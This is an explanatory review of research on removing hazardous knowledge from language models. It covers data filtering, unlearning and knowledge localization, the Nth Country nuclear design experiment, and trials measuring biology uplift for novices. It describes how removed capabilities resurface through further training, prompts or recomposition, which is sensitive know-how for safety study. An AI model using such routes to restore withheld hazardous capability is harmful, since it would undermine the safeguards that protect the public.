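The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the prompt included the abstract.

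Filtering had removed the facts but left the model able to read a technical passage and use it. In the rectangle example, this is like the user telling the learner the area rather than supplying a missing prerequisite such as multiplication. This is the easiest kind of recomposition, because the passage contains the answer. A user would gain more from a model that could combine several papers with the biology it still knows to reach a conclusion that none of the papers states. The experiment did not test this, but filtering does nothing to prevent it, because the developer keeps general biology on purpose.

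It is less clear how much this helps the user. An earlier version of *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that a filtered model with a search tool would probably add little, because people could use the search tool themselves. This argument is convincing when the user can find and understand the right passage, but less so when the passage is one of thousands or the user needs it explained. Only trials with people can show how much the model helps in those cases.

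Legitimate users benefit from the same ability. The earlier version suggests that a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) counts it as a success when a model can use unlearned knowledge that appears in the prompt, and calls this *contextual utility*.

A developer who wants to prevent such use has to add suppression. When O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with Circuit Breaking, the models were less likely to answer correctly even when given the abstract. This would hinder a biologist as much as anyone else. No combination of defences withstood every attack they tried.

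### Resurfacing or rebuilding

If a model regains a capability after a developer tries to remove it, the model may have kept the knowledge all along or may have rebuilt it. Researchers have repeatedly found that later training can restore unlearned knowledge. This often suggests that the model never lost the knowledge, but the later training may instead have taught it the same facts again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this criticism of common tests and recommends that evaluators add as little new information to the model as possible.

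*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) proposes a test for whether a model still contains a fact it appears to have lost. If someone can recover the fact using only unrelated information, it was still in the model's weights. Further training on general encyclopedia text did not increase the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models' knowledge of hazardous biology, so they do not seem to have contained any hidden knowledge of it. The other two results for those models measure how much knowledge was rebuilt, because both the related text and the abstracts contained what the filter had removed.

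Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge inside a model by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answers from its internal activity. Li and colleagues tried this on models unlearned with RMU, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and a more complex probe might have found more.

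Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's internal activity before and after unlearning. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the data that the model should forget, and let B be the original model's internal representation of that text. The information that B carries about Y has two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

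The first part, which Goel and colleagues call unlearned knowledge, is present only in the original model. The second part, which they call residual knowledge, is also present in the unlearned model. They found substantial residual knowledge after all the main unlearning methods they tried, on texts about invented authors, news and Harry Potter. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attempts to reconstruct the forgotten data.

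This is indirect evidence about resurfacing, because Y only marks whether a text is in the set to be forgotten. A model might distinguish such texts by subject or style without having retained their content. Running the same probe on a model that never trained on them could rule this out. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends judging unlearning against a model retrained without the texts to be forgotten, because tests of a model's answers alone can overestimate how much has been unlearned. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, which makes the comparison possible for biology.

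### How much nearby knowledge survives

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering does no damage to knowledge outside biology. Later studies measure the damage closer to the removed subject, using harmless subjects as stand-ins. Most report a model's *loss*, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

Shilov and colleagues tried *knowledge localization*, which confines a subject to one part of a model so that developers can delete that part after training. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and aimed to remove biology, which makes up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved units. For some of the other articles, they switched those units off during training so that the model would learn to do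 without them. They trained the whole model on the rest.

For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and a second without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The second model knew less biology than the first, although neither had trained on any article labelled as biology. Each article had only one label, so the medical and chemical articles must have taught the first model some biology. Removing the biology articles also made the first model worse at the neighbouring subjects than a model trained on everything.

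Localization removed more biology than either filter. It damaged the neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but more than the weak one. It also slowed training, which was equivalent to wasting about 5 percent of the computation. The removal was no more durable than with strict filtering, since both models needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model.

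The main advantage of localization is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained another model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. Most of what the model learned from that text still ended up in the reserved units. After they deleted those units, the model's Spanish was only as good as ordinary training on about one million Spanish tokens would have made it, though its training data included 144 million unlabelled ones.

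Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, address the same problem by filtering words and phrases instead of whole documents. If an article about farming contains two sentences on an infection, a document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep those sentences. Keeping them can matter, because models can learn from scattered text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

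Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the model either was not trained to predict them or saw a placeholder instead. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

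*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering by training against the removed subject. Its models learn from filtered text, but after every 50 steps they take one step of gradient ascent, the reverse of ordinary training, on some of the medical documents the filter removed. The table gives results for models with about one billion parameters. The first two columns show how much higher the loss on correct answers was than in an unfiltered model. The last shows how much medical text a model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, relative to a model trained with document filtering.

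| Method | Medicine: added loss | Biology: added loss | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 4.09 | 0.59 | 20.4 |

Gradient ascent added about seven times as much loss in medicine as in biology, compared with about three times as much for both token and document filtering. Token filtering therefore removed more medical knowledge than document filtering here but was no more selective. This result is less favourable to token filtering than Rathi and Radford's own comparison, but the two teams used different thresholds and measures, so their findings may not conflict much.

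The factor of 20 is also less impressive in absolute terms, because the model trained with gradient ascent caught up after about two million tokens, roughly 0.01 percent as many as it was originally trained on. Part of what it learned was probably how medical papers are written, so it may have caught up on this measure before it knew as much medicine.

### What larger models still learn

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They tested ordinary filtering and a form of localization that puts each hazardous subject in its own removable module. They also found that the larger models were still better at the removed subject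 than the smaller ones. The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, and a large filtered model may be able to do more than a small unfiltered one.

Some of that improvement is just better prediction of ordinary English, which a loss on text cannot separate from knowledge of the subject. An experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text avoids this problem. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed a class of proteins from the training data and checked the models' predictions against laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predictions and measurements for that class rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones, or 36 percent as much (uncertainty range 13 to 60 percent).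 On other proteins, the filtered models improved as much as the unfiltered ones.

Roughly a third of the improvement on the removed class came from proteins outside it. The model rebuilt this part from retained data during training, although nobody was trying to make it do so. The filter had left in some close relatives of the removed proteins, which may explain part of the effect. The removal was also not durable, since a modest amount of further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance.

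None of these experiments tests whether a filtered model can work out missing knowledge by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues' models were not trained to follow instructions and did not write out reasoning before answering.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse for very capable models, which might learn a dangerous capability from the few passages a filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives a monitor more to read. Roland and colleagues similarly argue that a user who has to feed a model large amounts of specialised text is easier to notice than one who asks a short question. Neither argument applies to a model that people can download and run themselves, and the first becomes weaker as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

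Anthropic, which collaborated on the removable modules, says some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. This is a practical version of the general argument against selective deletion. The Wikipedia experiment shows mild entanglement, with biology and neighbouring subjects each contributing to the other.

### What developers disclose

Developers have published much less about the filters they use on their own products. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading companies that mention filtering harmful content, but none of them says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers filtered out duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work content, and left filtering for individual harms to future models. Anthropic has not used the removable modules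 in any of its Claude models. So when a commercial model declines a question about hazardous biology, an outsider usually cannot tell from the developer's report whether the model lacks the knowledge or is only withholding it.

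## What physicists rebuilt from open literature in the Nth Country Experiment

Governments withheld dangerous knowledge long before AI developers began filtering it. The United States has kept nuclear weapon designs secret since the 1940s, while much of the related physics and engineering has been public. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designs these weapons, tested how much protection this secrecy gave by asking young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources.

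The experiment's name comes from the worry that more countries would build nuclear weapons. Analysts had asked which country would be the fourth to do so, and after France did in 1960, they began to speak of an "Nth country". President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

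### The physicists and their rules

James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, edited the official account, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967). It records that David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964 and worked on the project half-time. Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had finished doctorates in physics in 1964, on subjects such as the behaviour of liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a regular course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken one for a semester.

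The physicists had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield. The rules did not specify what yield counted as significant. The physicists could use any unclassified information. They could also ask a committee of senior staff for calculations and experiments, in place of the support a real country's scientists would have. The committee answered using only public knowledge, volunteered nothing, and ran at least some of the experiments only on paper.

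Every exchange with the committee had to be in writing, because the physicists might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. This rule also made the work harder. Dobson and Selden report that they spent much time wording their requests, and that early on they put off some questions and dropped others to avoid looking foolish. Frank adds that they never had to explain and defend their ideas to colleagues with other kinds of expertise, as designers normally do.

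The physicists' work was much easier because the experiment left out the production of the nuclear material and, under its rules, they assumed that "any material may be fabricated in any shape".

The laboratory expected the project to last a year. It took two and a half, with about three person-years of work, because the physicists kept underestimating how much remained. They had a complete first design by December 1965, then began calculations that they expected to finish in a month or two. These led to what they called a completely new level of understanding. They wrote that they would have submitted a design based on what they already understood if they had known how long that would take. In knowledge space theory's terms, they could identify the next item to learn but not the ones beyond it.

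The figure of three person-years overstates the effort in one way, because *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) attributes almost half of that time to writing reports, although the writing also helped the physicists clarify their ideas. The physicists chose the harder of the two kinds of bomb built in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and said they could have submitted the simpler kind much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared less about interesting problems and more about quick results.

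### Hints that got past the rules

The experiment was a fair test only if the physicists learned nothing from classified information, just as a test of a model trained only on old text is fair only if no newer text gets into the training data. The physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory, so they kept a list of everything that might have given them a hint. It includes a paperweight on a colleague's desk and a seminar notice distributed before it was declassified. When a colleague began telling Dobson, one of the physicists, what had surprised him most about certain weapons, Dobson cut him off and left.

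Dobson noted that none of these remarks would have counted as a leak if they had come from someone ignorant of weapons. They were informative only because he knew the speakers had the secret knowledge. The reviewers who declassified the report removed much of this list, so outsiders can't tell how much the hints helped. The physicists thought they had learned very little from the hints.

They also knew that a bomb could be built, a large hint that no rule could have taken away. The wartime scientists at Los Alamos, where the first bombs were designed, had started without that assurance and without the large scientific literature published since 1945. A developer who filters a subject out of a model's training data faces the same problem, since the model will still learn from news stories and history books that it exists.

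### Whether the design would have worked

In April 1967 the committee "tested" the final design by having the laboratory calculate what it would do, without anyone building it. The committee held a small party for the physicists, with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

The physicists believed their design was credible without a real test. The two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, ran the design through Livermore's computer programs, which the physicists had not been allowed to use, and got results that disagreed with two of the physicists' figures. In one of the few sentences that survive from their critique, they wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Censors have removed their overall verdict.

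Journalists who interviewed Dobson and Selden decades later were more confident. Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) presents the experiment as proof that three postdoctoral researchers with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb. Dobson recalled Frank telling them that their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Alex Wellerstein disputes this reading in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012). He points out that nothing in the released summary shows that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. He also notes that "the same order of magnitude" is vague and comes from an old recollection. He suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, if any. He concludes that people should not cite the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy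 to design.

A briefing made public since then, which Dobson and colleagues reproduce, weakens part of his case. In it, Frank told officials that the experiment had used only public sources and had succeeded, and that both facts were unclassified. So the laboratory did regard the design as a success. But the details that would show what it meant by success are still secret, and a design can be credible enough to worry a government even if it would not perform as its designers predicted. The safest reading is that the physicists got most of the way to a workable design on paper and were more certain of it than they had reason to be.

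That overconfidence matters for recomposition because the physicists could check their design only against their own understanding, which was itself in doubt, whereas a model can test a program it has written if it is able to run it. Wellerstein argues that American and Soviet designers trust their weapons because thousands of test explosions have corrected their equations, and reading cannot replace those corrections.

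### From paper to a working device

Building a weapon would have required more than a correct design. An appendix to the summary estimates that a plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive, which published the summary after the Energy Department partly declassified it in 1995, still regards access to the material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The assumption that any part could be made in any shape removed a second barrier from the experiment, the skill needed to make the parts.

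Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 1995 that this skill is a much larger obstacle than people suppose. They contrast explicit knowledge, which someone can write down and send to a stranger, with *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by practice and have not fully written down. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since most cyclists could not say how they stay upright and nobody learns from a list of instructions. In a newspaper summary of their work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they conclude that nuclear weapons could to some extent be "uninvented". If the designers retired without training successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost, and a later generation could recover it only by a process much like the original invention.

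Their evidence is mostly historical. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, yet the laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. British scientists, several of whom had worked on the original, also took longer than the Americans and produced a noticeably different design.

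MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers, who insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

Frank had made a similar point in 1968. He told his audiences that many people believed in a secret that could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper, while most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. Yet he said this while introducing an experiment in which three newcomers had apparently gained that understanding from a library.

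### How far the argument from tacit knowledge goes

The Soviet and British delays are weaker evidence than they first appear because both countries had to produce their own nuclear material, and the Soviet Union did so in an economy wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but the total of four years doesn't separate time spent on material from time lost to missing skill. The British case is stronger evidence because Britain had people with first-hand experience, although this also means that losing every experienced designer could cause a longer delay than Britain's.

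They also concede that their research does not rule out a crude device made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. Their argument is therefore strongest for reliable, sophisticated weapons. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, adds that the importance of tacit knowledge is open to dispute, and that the sides people take tend to follow their social interests. For example, supporters of disarmament and laboratories seeking funds to preserve weapons skills both have a reason to think those skills are fragile.

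Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and that the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that process.

The Nth Country Experiment counts against the idea that design itself requires an apprenticeship with experienced designers, because the physicists had no such teachers and still satisfied the laboratory. The reviewers did doubt the yield, as one would expect with designers who lacked the judgement that comes with practice. The experiment doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because its rules left out most of the work in which they think practical skill matters.

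Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the two sociologists' definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This leaves open whether such knowledge can be written down at all. A model trained on text can't learn or pass on a skill that nobody can put into words, but if the skill just hasn't been written down yet, the protection lasts only until somebody does it.

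### When public facts add up to a secret

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if it is worked out entirely from public sources. The laboratory therefore had to give the physicists security clearances so they could lawfully keep their own notes.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) applies more generally. It allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship. The association or relationship must meet the standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

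*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes classification by association, in which two or more unclassified facts about nuclear information combine to make a classified statement. The combination works by deduction. For example, someone who learns from one notice that a company's director is flying to Oslo on Monday, and from another that a rival is signing a merger there that day, could deduce that the two companies are probably merging.

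In classification by compilation, a large set of often similar items becomes sensitive because of its selection, arrangement or completeness. For example, a full list of employees' room numbers shows how an organisation works, although a single number gives little away. Officials normally mark which paragraphs of a secret document are secret, but the regulation forbids this for a document classified by compilation, presumably because no paragraph would be secret by itself. A filter that judges training documents one at a time can similarly miss information that is sensitive only in combination, as with the documents about the hidden cities.

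The censors seem to have applied similar reasoning to the experiment when they removed the physicists' bibliography, although every work on it was public. Such a list is valuable because it saves the reader from having to search for the right works. Dobson and Selden said a major part of their problem had been coming up with the right questions, and a list of the right books would answer some of those questions.

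These rules show that officials think harmless parts can make a sensitive whole, but not how often this happens or how hard it is to do. The rules restrict the compilation but leave the parts available. In AI safety terms, this is closer to suppression than removal, because an outsider with the same library can assemble the collection again.

### How much the case says about AI models

Secrecy withheld much less from the physicists than a data filter withholds from a model. They had no access to classified documents but could use everything else, including the public literature closest to the secret. A developer's filter tries to remove that literature too. The physicists were therefore most like a filtered model that can search a good library.

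The physicists also kept an unusually large set of prerequisites. They had doctorates, years to work, and a weapons laboratory that would run calculations for them and supply the results of experiments. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not. He placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and said the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research.

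A leading model of late 2026 has some of these prerequisites. Its training data includes more physics than any postdoctoral researcher has read, and three person-years of work is a smaller obstacle because the model can run in many copies. It can't supply unpublished experimental results, and somebody would still have to do the work that the experiment's rules treated as done. For a capability that ends in a physical object, removing written knowledge from a model therefore protects most against people who have the material, equipment and practical skill and lack only the design. Few people are in that position, but they would gain the most from a recomposed design.

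Livermore ran the experiment once, with no comparison teams of weaker physicists or of people working without the laboratory's support. The result therefore can't show how much of the success came from the public literature and how much from the people reading it. This is why current trials give novices the same task with and without a model.

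## What novices achieve with a model's help

*Uplift* is how much more people achieve with a model than without it. Suppose 120 people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf that rises to a set height. Sixty have a model and the internet, and 18 of them succeed. The other 60 have only the internet, and 12 succeed. The success rates are 30 and 20 percent, so the uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio.

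A ratio can look large when the difference is tiny. A model that raised success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would double it, but add only one success per 1,000 attempts. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares odds (successes divided by failures). When success is common, the odds ratio exaggerates the plain ratio. The table gives all three measures for the bakers, with 95 percent confidence intervals. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true value.

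| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30% − 20% | 10 points | −5 to 25 points |
| Ratio | 30% ÷ 20% | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| Odds ratio | (18 ÷ 42) ÷ (12 ÷ 48) | 1.7 | 0.7 to 4.0 |

With 60 people in each group, the results are consistent with a model that slightly hinders bakers or one that nearly triples their success. With 600 in each group, the plausible range for the difference would narrow to between 5 and 15 points. A trial that finds no significant uplift may therefore have missed a real one, so the size of the effect it could have missed matters.

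The people without the model are the *control group*. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them probably comes from the model. The control group has internet access because anyone attempting the task outside a trial would have it too. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the right comparison is the most easily accessible alternative. If the control group had no internet access, the model's measured benefit would include help that a search engine could have supplied.

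### Trials on written tasks

The first trials found little evidence that models helped. RAND, a US policy research institute, and OpenAI each published one in 2024, using written tasks about biological threats. RAND found no significant difference between plans made with a model and plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, those with access scored 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

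By 2025 Anthropic was reporting clear uplift. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic attributes the change since the earlier null result to better models, which probably explain most of it. But Anthropic had also removed the model's safeguards, whereas RAND's participants had to deal with refusals. When a model refuses requests, a trial measures the effect of suppression as well as the model's knowledge.

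*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47, who could program, each typically did one longer task, either with models or without them. Novices with access could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the models' answers.

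Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, but the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The results on written questions come from only ten people, so they are a weaker guide to how much models would help novices in general.

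Models did not help on one set of problems. Novices with models scored 0.534 and the control group scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone had received the published paper the problems were based on, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore had to read for the answers rather than search for information. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. If the explanation is right, a user who already has the right document may gain little even from a model with all its knowledge intact, so removing knowledge from the model would make little difference to that user.

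### When the pair does worse than the model

On most tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices using models. On a molecular biology test, the model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211. But a few participants found some of those questions posted in full online, which may have raised the human scores.

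The argument from union describes what a user and a model could do together if each knew when to trust the other, so it may overstate what novices achieve in practice. A novice who overrules a model's correct answer loses the benefit of that answer. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits this explanation. Uplift could therefore rise as people learn when to rely on the models, even if the models don't change.

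Safeguards seem to have done little to limit the results. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of participants who had models did not indicate any difficulty with the safeguards.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of practical work. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that stand in for a longer procedure in virology. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

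All participants received four hours of training in using models. The study then randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block hazardous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

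The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Given the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2, so its null result is weak evidence against a moderate effect.

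The secondary results lean towards some uplift. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was on a routine skill, which 68.8 percent of that group mastered, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant. But this comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, and the people who stayed in the model group may differ from those who stayed in the control group.

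After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end makes a very large effect unlikely for mid-2025 models.

The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and at 21 of them, more of the people with models reached the step than of those without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because most steps require the earlier ones, so a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead. It still suggests that models helped people begin.

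Forecasters expect that even a large uplift in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an attack in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, when asked about a future repeat of the trial, they associated a fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Trials in developers' system cards

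Anthropic publishes smaller trials in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates instead of novices. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure. Graders checked it for 18 errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
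|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview scored significantly higher on average than six others who had only the internet. But no participant wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. The higher average is a kind of uplift, but it does not show that more people would succeed.

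In the table, biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than those with the older Opus 4.5. This could be due to chance, since the groups were small, or to differences in how the two trials were run. As with the novices, there is no sign that the participants did better than the model alone.

The groups in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 were smaller still. In one trial, Anthropic gave the model to seven chemists with doctorates and compared them with three who had only the internet. It reports significant uplift, but a comparison group of three is far too small to show how much. Another trial used five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. This is close to the pooling described in the argument from union, with the missing pieces spread over three people and a model. All five teams' plans still had critical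 gaps.

Developers also rely on expert opinion, which is quicker to collect than trial results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the OpenAI model gave experts meaningful uplift, though human input was still necessary. This was the testers' judgement, not the result of a comparison with a control group. By September 2026, Anthropic was saying it might skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

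As a precaution, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. It does not treat the model as able to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. When Anthropic applied the first classification to Mythos 5, it said it was hard to tell with confidence whether that model had crossed the threshold.

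### Why written scores run ahead of laboratory results

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet novices who could use o3 and competing models for eight weeks were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than novices who could not.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions and include the relevant details in technical language, while a novice may not know which details matter or when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that people who had models lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

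Benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may also miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026). Some skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

In a long task, a practical step that the model doesn't help with can also make uplift harder to detect. Suppose half of the novices can work out what to do, and 15 percent of those can then do it by hand, so 7.5 percent succeed. If a model raises the first figure to 90 percent and leaves the second alone, 13.5 percent succeed, which is 1.8 times as many. A written test would show a gain of 40 points, but the practical test would show a gain of only six, and it would take roughly 400 people in each group to detect that reliably.

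### Is practical skill still the barrier?

Some people read the laboratory result as confirmation that the need for tacit knowledge still protects against novices with a model. YouTube's ranking above the models and the small number of people who finished both support this reading.

Anthropic had reached a different view after a 2024 pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The model made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than many had claimed. However, the procedures were easy, and eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The later trial gives this view some further support, because more than half of the control group managed a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard, since people usually learn it from a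 mentor.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that separates the two kinds of failure for one task. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, a step that needs no manual skill. In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several things, only some of which were right. The researchers checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those completed the task.

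Of the people who had made the right choices, about 21 percent succeeded on the original count and 41 percent on the new one. So the practical work was less of a barrier than it had seemed, and more people failed because of wrong choices, often following wrong advice from the models, than because of poor technique. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose well may also be better at the practical work.

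The practical barrier remains, since 17 of the 29 people who had made the right choices still failed. The recount explains why the models didn't help more, but it covers only the model group. Measuring uplift also requires knowing how many people would have succeeded with the internet alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. The step where so many people failed required ordinary molecular biology, which a developer who removes only hazardous knowledge would keep. If better general knowledge gets people past that step, it should do so in a filtered model too.

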